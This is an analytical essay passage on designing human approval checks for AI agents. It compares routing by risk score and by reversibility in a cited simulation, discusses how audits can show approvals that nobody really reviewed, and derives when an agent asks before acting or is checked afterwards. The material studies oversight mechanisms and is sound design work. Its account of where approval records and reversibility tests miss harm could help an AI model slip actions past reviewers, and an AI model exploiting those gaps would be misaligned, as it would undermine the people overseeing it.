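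*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, gives the general case for written rules. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder for a manipulator to get around. They make most sense when errors would be very serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. All three conditions often hold for an agent with access to a company's money and servers.

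Anthropic nevertheless generally prefers to cultivate judgement. Askell and colleagues point out that rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when followed rigidly in cases where they don't serve their purpose. They also say that an unhelpful response isn't automatically safe, which is a reason not to treat a needless question as harmless.

The developers of *irredux*, the program that prompts only for actions a snapshot can't undo, have tried to measure the advantage of a reversibility test. Their argument is that a risk score can overlook actions that look ordinary but are permanent, such as deleting a user's account. They simulated 119 agent actions, choosing which ones to send to a human reviewer either by risk score or by reversibility:

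| | Risk score | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to a person | 26 | 18 |
| Expected loss, on the simulation's scale | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Loss on harmful actions | 0.057 | 0.045 |

The reversibility version did better with fewer reviews, but the developers assumed the error rates, the prices of the AI models and the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. They say that simulated scenarios offer no honest way to measure any of these. The reversibility version won at all 49 combinations of prices and error rates that they tried, so the result doesn't depend on one particular combination, but this doesn't show that any of the combinations is realistic.

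The simulation also provides little evidence about when an agent should ask first. According to the documentation, the whole benefit came from setting a minimum strength for the model that handles each action, based on how reversible the action is. A company could do this without changing its approval rule.

The developers did measure how their software classifies the 119 actions. They report that 17 (14.3%) "cannot be taken back". The software classified only three of these as irreversible and could not classify the other 14. Treating an unknown action as permanent is a sensible precaution, but most of the caution here comes from not knowing what the action does.

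Both kinds of counterexample weaken the argument from auditing. For example, when an agent must ask before every irreversible action, including those that don't matter, an auditor can confirm that it asked before each of its 50 replies and that somebody clicked "approve" each time. The record shows full compliance whether or not the principal read the one reply that admitted fault. To find out, the auditor would need evidence about the review itself, such as how long each approval took.

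Even an accurate audit can miss serious harm caused by a reversible action. If the agent restarts the payment service and an engineer rolls it back, the auditor finds no violation because the rule allowed the restart. The agent didn't misjudge the harm or misread its instructions, because nobody had told it to consider either.

The defence is therefore a good argument for firm limits, but it doesn't favour reversibility over other limits. An auditor can check whether a payment exceeded $10,000 or a message went to more than 1,000 people at least as easily as whether somebody could have undone the payment or message. Software can enforce those limits without relying on the agent's estimate of harm. Reversibility is often less clear-cut. In Sufi's review of tool labels, about half of his ratings differed from the registry's.

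A fixed reversibility test still has one advantage over listed limits, which cover only the dangers a designer has thought of. The test requires the agent to ask about unfamiliar irreversible actions, so it covers some dangers that nobody foresaw. It is a reasonable default for a new tool until the company has enough experience to write better limits.

### Checking afterwards

Reversibility may be more useful for deciding when the principal should check an action. Under this proposal, the size of the harm and the chance of an objection determine whether a check is needed. If it is, the agent asks before taking an irreversible action, but takes a reversible one immediately and has the principal review it afterwards.

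A later check removes the delay but lets some harm happen first. Let L be the harm that remains if the principal reviews an unwanted action afterwards and has it undone, including the cost of undoing it and any residue. Let D be the cost of making the action wait for approval. If the principal spends the same attention and catches the same share of mistakes either way, asking first is better when

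p × q × L > D

L equals H for an irreversible action, because a later check prevents nothing, but can range from almost zero to nearly all of H for a reversible one. The table uses q = 0.8 and the earlier figures, with an assumed 10% chance of an objection to the discount change.

| Action and later check | L | p × q × L |
|---|---|---|
| Discount change, corrected within an hour | $500 | $40 |
| Payment restart, rolled back after ten minutes | $10,500 | $840 |
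| Payment restart, reviewed that evening | $20,500 | $1,640 |
| $200,000 transfer, returned the next day | $13,044 | $313 |
| Mailing 50,000 customers | $30,000 | $1,200 |

The proposal works well for the discount because a review within an hour prevents nearly all of the $30,000 that the wrong setting would cost over a weekend. The agent should make the change before getting approval if waiting would cost more than $40, for example because a sale is about to begin.

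It fails for the payment restart. By the time the principal reads a report that evening, an engineer has restored the service and the company has lost the sales. Even a principal who reads the report immediately can save only about half the money. Although the restart is fully reversible, the agent should ask first unless the delay would cost more than $840.

The transfer fails for another reason. Noticing the mistake after a day instead of a month saves most of the interest, but if it saves nothing else, the company still spends $3,000 on recovery and may never get the money back. If the bank held the payment for an hour before releasing it, cancelling during that hour would cost almost nothing, so a later check would be enough as long as somebody made it in time.

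Sometimes the agent should act first even though a later check can't repair everything. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which approve or decline a payment within milliseconds. If the system wrongly blocks a card, the customer may be unable to pay at the till, and unblocking the card that evening doesn't help. But having a person review each payment first would hold up every customer in the shop, so the bank limits what the system may do and reviews its decisions later.

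The agent should also restart the service without waiting for permission when payments have already failed, and then report it. A restart can interrupt very little at that point, while each minute of waiting costs $1,000.

Reversibility therefore only partly determines when a check should happen. A later check can't undo an irreversible action, so the agent should ask before taking one whenever a check is worth the delay. If the action is reversible, the designer still has to work out how much harm will happen before anyone reverses it. A company that applied this to AWS's "notify" tier would put the discount change there and require approval for the daytime payment restart.
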